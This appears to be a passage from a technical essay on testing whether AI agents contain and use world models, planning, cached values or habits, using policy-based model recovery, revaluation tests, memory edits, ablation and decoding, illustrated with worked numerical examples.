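The method for recovering the model works like a series of bets. Suppose going left from the junction leads to X 70 per cent of the time, and the agent can return to the junction from both rooms. The agent has to go left ten times, but first it presses a red or a blue button. If it presses red, it wins by reaching X at most *k* times, and if it presses blue, it wins by reaching X more than *k* times. The researcher gradually raises *k* and records which button the agent presses at each value.

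| k | Chance of winning with red | Chance of winning with blue | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The agent switches to red at 7. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

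Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent must achieve a goal with its first move, its choice doesn't show how likely that move is to succeed. An agent might choose the left door to reach X whether both doors lead there 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent of the time.

In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method's average error fell from 0.171, for agents that had seen 500 random steps and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for agents that had seen 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200. The method worked even though the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from a planner's choices. But these agents planned with explicit models they had learned, so the experiment couldn't show whether agents without a planner contain a model.

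### Why a recovered model may be unused

The bets with ten attempts also show why recovering a model from an agent doesn't prove that the agent plans. An agent could pass them with a ten-entry table that lists blue for *k* from 1 to 6 and red for *k* from 7 to 10. The algorithm would recover 0.65 from this table, just as it does from an agent that calculates the odds. The table doesn't need to contain this probability, because the algorithm calculates it from the entries.

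Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. That is a reasonable claim about what an agent has to learn, since a policy this good carries the same information as a model. But it doesn't settle how the agent chooses actions, because they define a policy as any map from histories and goals to actions, which includes a table.

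Changing the environment makes the method more useful for diagnosis. Suppose a memory agent's notebook contains the entry "left led to X 7 times in 10", and a researcher changes the 7 to a 3. If the agent's choices depend on the notebook, its switch from blue to red should move from 7 to 3, and the recovered probability should fall from 0.65 to 0.25. If its choices depend on a ten-entry table in its weights, the recovered probability would still be 0.65. If the switch moves, the agent is using the entry, but it could be using a simple rule that compares *k* with the number in the note.

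Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. An optimal agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. The proof only requires the agent to get its first action right, the choice between the two bets. After that it can wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and wandering will eventually bring it back to the junction. It can also achieve a goal without knowing that it has. An agent can therefore "contain a world model" in the theorem's sense even if it can't tell where it is and moves at random after its first action.

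Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals the agent needs to master. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Ignoring constant factors, an environment with three states and two actions has about 2⁶⁴ goals at depth 1 and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ at depth 2. For goals with only two alternatives, the numbers are 2¹² and 2²⁴, and these goals are enough to recover the model. A table for every goal is infeasible, but a table for the goals that a proof or experiment uses can be small.

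A different objection concerns the agents themselves. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if a deterministic agent considers only its current state and goal, and is less than optimal, it can't satisfy a fixed bound on failure for goals of every depth. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Their error bound is

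1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.7, n = 20 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.056. Outside the certified transitions, a model that fits the agent's behaviour can differ from the real environment. This suits a memory agent that has explored only half a building, because a researcher can ask which doors it knows about without assuming it knows them all.

Cached values can also contain a model. Suppose an agent's value for going left is 8.2, and its rewards are 10 in room X and 4 in room Y. If those are the only possible destinations, going left must lead to X 70 per cent of the time, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If it could also lead to a third room, Z, with a reward of 7, the same value could mean a 40 per cent chance of X and a 60 per cent chance of Z. A second cached value for going left, from a task in which only X gives a reward of 1, would distinguish these cases,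 because it would be 0.7 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved that values for a rich enough set of goals determine a unique model, and developed a method to extract it. In three versions of a small grid world called FourRooms, they recovered the transitions almost perfectly from values for 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 goals when wind disturbed them, and 20 goals when the agent could be teleported. They also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to given positions. Policies trained entirely inside that model performed almost optimally on goals about the arm's speed, which the original agent had never practised. The agent's values contained the information needed for these goals, but using it required an extraction algorithm and further training.

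### Habits without values

Some behavior may also come from neither cached values nor planning. In 2019 Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued that habits are repeated responses that don't depend on values. On this view, going left many times makes an agent more likely to go left again, whatever reward it earned. *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike, who distinguished a law of exercise, about repetition, from a law of effect, about outcomes.

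Zhang and colleagues use the following rule for the strength H of a habit, which ranges from 0 to 1:

H ← H − dH + g(1 − H) × behaviour × cue

The rule has no term for reward. The behaviour and the cue are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, *g* is the growth rate and *d* is the decay rate. With g = 0.2 and d = 0.05, a habit that starts at 0 has a strength of 0.2 after one trip to the left, 0.35 after two and 0.46 after three, and it levels off at 0.8.

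They used the rule to predict whether people in two studies, with 40 and 79 participants, would brush their teeth. It did better than the participants' ratings of their habits in both studies, and better than the frequency of past brushing in the larger one. These comparisons support the rule as a measure of habit but can't show that cached values play no part, because none of the competing models included them.

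A standard revaluation test can't distinguish the two kinds of habit, because both keep the agent going left after the researcher empties X. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* also lists persistence after devaluation as something both theories predict.

Researchers could distinguish cached values from value-free habits by varying repetition separately from reward. Suppose both rooms hold a reward of 5, but the researcher locks the right door on 90 of 100 training trials. With a learning rate of 0.5, ten trips through the right door raise its cached value from 0 to 4.995, so an agent that uses cached values has almost no reason to prefer either door. An agent with a value-free habit would go left, because it has gone left more often. Language-model agents that copy actions from their notes resemble the habit-driven agent, so a researcher who calls both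 mechanisms "model-free" should say which one the evidence supports.

### Mixtures that change with the situation

An agent can have several controllers and rely on them to different degrees. In animals, *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an influential theory in which goal-directed control comes first and habit takes over with training. The balance can also change from one moment to the next. GEMS, a language-model agent by Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, has a memory of habits, each pairing a cue with an action and a strength. A planner uses a language model to predict what each candidate action would lead to, and scores the result. The agent then takes the action with the highest total:

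U = w_G Q + w_H H

w_G = ρ(1 − F), and w_H = 1 − w_G

Q is the planner's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and H is the strength of the habit. The constant ρ is the agent's usual reliance on planning, and F rises with simulated stress, exhaustion and mental load. Bao and colleagues adapted the formula for U from Miller and colleagues (2019).

Suppose ρ is 0.6, the habit of going left has a strength of 0.5, and the planner divides each reward by 10 to get its score. Room X originally held 10, and Y still holds 4. After a researcher lowers the reward in X, the totals are:

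| Reward in X | F | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Right |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.12 | Left |
| 3 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 | Left |

The same agent passes the revaluation test when it is not under stress and X is empty, but fails under stress or when X still holds a little. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews human experiments and reports a similar pattern. Weak or incomplete devaluation left people's cue-driven responses intact, while strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them. One failed test is therefore poor evidence that an agent can't plan. Researchers should vary the size of the change and the load on the agent, for instance by filling its context with another task.

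Bao and colleagues built this mixture into their agent and used a language model to set the strengths of its habits. GEMS shows that such an agent is possible, but not that ordinary language-model agents work this way.

### The case for keeping the division

Two categories seem too few to cover value-free habits, successor representations and shifting mixtures. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* similarly argues that a general division between goal-dependent and goal-independent behaviour isn't useful in human research, and that researchers should ask which parts of the process depend on goals. The forum post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* offers a spectrum instead, from lookup tables fixed during training, through in-context learners, to agents that keep adapting to their situation.

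The distinction between planning and using cached values is still useful for predicting how an agent will respond to particular changes. When routes are swapped, for example, the two mechanisms predict different first choices, as the revaluation tests showed. The same agent can plan in some situations and use cached values in others, and the distinction is useful even if some mechanisms fit neither category.

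This also weakens the lookup-table argument. A table that follows every change of route within some range makes the same predictions as a planner in that range, so someone who only wants to know what the agent will do there can ignore the difference. The difference matters outside that range, where the table has no entries. The dispute over whether the maze transformer is "neither" model-free nor model-based also matters less, since both sides can agree on which edits should change its moves.

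### Reading the four kinds of test together

The table combines results from revaluation, memory editing, component removal and decoding. "Removal" means disabling a component while the agent is making its choice, and "decoding" includes editing whatever the probe finds.

| Pattern of results | Accounts it favours | Accounts still possible | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rewards and routes change the first choice. Editing a stored transition does too. Removing the planner restores the old choice. The route becomes decodable after retrieval, and editing it changes the choice. | Planning at the moment of choice | A large table, or learned responses to the tested layouts (as in latent-state imitation) | Longer routes in new layouts |
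| New rewards change the choice, but new routes don't. Editing stored rewards works, but editing single transitions doesn't. Removing the table of long-run predictions abolishes the adjustment. Long-run destinations are decodable. | Successor representation | A planner that learns routes slowly | Change one reward so that a different route becomes best |
| Both changes work, but only after a pause. Editing transitions works only before the pause. Removing the planner afterwards has no effect. Revised values are decodable in the memory. | Planning in advance, through replay or written advice | A planner that takes time to retrieve new facts | Allow the pause but block updates to values and advice |
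| Neither change works. Editing a stored value changes the choice. Removing the planner has no effect. Values are decodable, and editing them changes the choice. | Cached values | A planner that never retrieved the new fact | Put the new fact into the retrieved text |
| Neither change works. Editing the recorded action changes the choice, but editing its reward doesn't. Removing the planner has no effect. The old action is decodable, and editing it changes the choice. | Copying, or a value-free habit | An agent that treats the old action as evidence about the best door | State in the memory that the old action was random |
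| Neither change works. Editing or erasing the memory has no effect. Removing the planner has none either. A map is decodable, but editing it does nothing. | A habit in the weights | An old map in the weights, with a backup planner or an edit that missed the map in use | New buildings, with several components removed together |
| Results of all four kinds vary with load or with the size of the change. | A mixture of controllers | One planner that makes more errors under load | Vary repetition and load separately |

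The sixth pattern needs the most care, because of self-repair and because the agent may not use the decoded map.

### One agent, worked through

A hypothetical agent has a notebook of transitions, a separate store of values for doors, and a planning module that reads the notebook. Each building has two doors, each with a two-step route behind it. Researchers give the agent the planning test from the double dissociation, in which they swap the routes after learning and block updates to the stored values. In a separate experiment, they swap nothing and edit either the notebook or the stored values to favour the other door. They use 200 new buildings for each test.

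The agent may use only stored values. It may always have a correct plan, but stored values override it on 28 per cent of trials. Or it may plan successfully on only 72 per cent of trials and use stored values on the rest.

| Test | Stored values only | Always plans, values override | Plans on 72%, values otherwise | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after the swap | 0 | 72 | 72 | 70 |
| Same, stored values emptied | 50 | 100 | 86 | 87 |
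| Same, planner disabled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Same, both removed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Follows edited transitions | 0 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| Follows edited values | 100 | 28 | 28 | 26 |

The swap and the edits rule out stored values as the whole explanation. They can't separate the other two accounts, but emptying the stored values can. If the agent always had a correct plan, it would still choose correctly every time. If it plans on 72 per cent of trials and guesses on the other 28 per cent, half the guesses should be right, giving 72 + 14 = 86 per cent correct. With 200 buildings, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the observed 87 per cent fits an agent that plans on some trials, not one that always has a correct plan.

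The decoding results are consistent with this. Before the agent retrieves its notes, a probe correctly identifies the room that the left door now leads to in 52 per cent of buildings, which is about chance. After retrieval, the probe is correct in 84 per cent. Editing the agent's representation of that room changes its choice in 69 per cent of buildings, compared with 4 per cent for random edits of the same size.

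These results match the first pattern in the table, with stored values as a fallback. The agent could still have learned a set of responses to two-step layouts, so the next experiment doubles the length of the routes, again with the stored values emptied. If the agent follows each step correctly 85 per cent of the time, it completes two steps on about 72 per cent of trials and four on about 52 per cent. Guessing on the remaining four-step trials would bring its score to 76 per cent. The agent scores 75 per cent, close to that prediction and well above the 50 per cent expected if it had learned responses only for two-step layouts.

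Finally, the researchers return to the two-step routes, restore the stored values and allow a pause in which the agent can update them. Its score after a swap rises from 70 to 93. If the agent still plans on 72 per cent of trials when it chooses, it must have corrected its stored values in about three quarters of the remaining buildings, since 72 + 0.75 × 28 = 93. It therefore plans both in advance and when it chooses, so testing it only after a pause would overestimate how well it copes with a sudden change.
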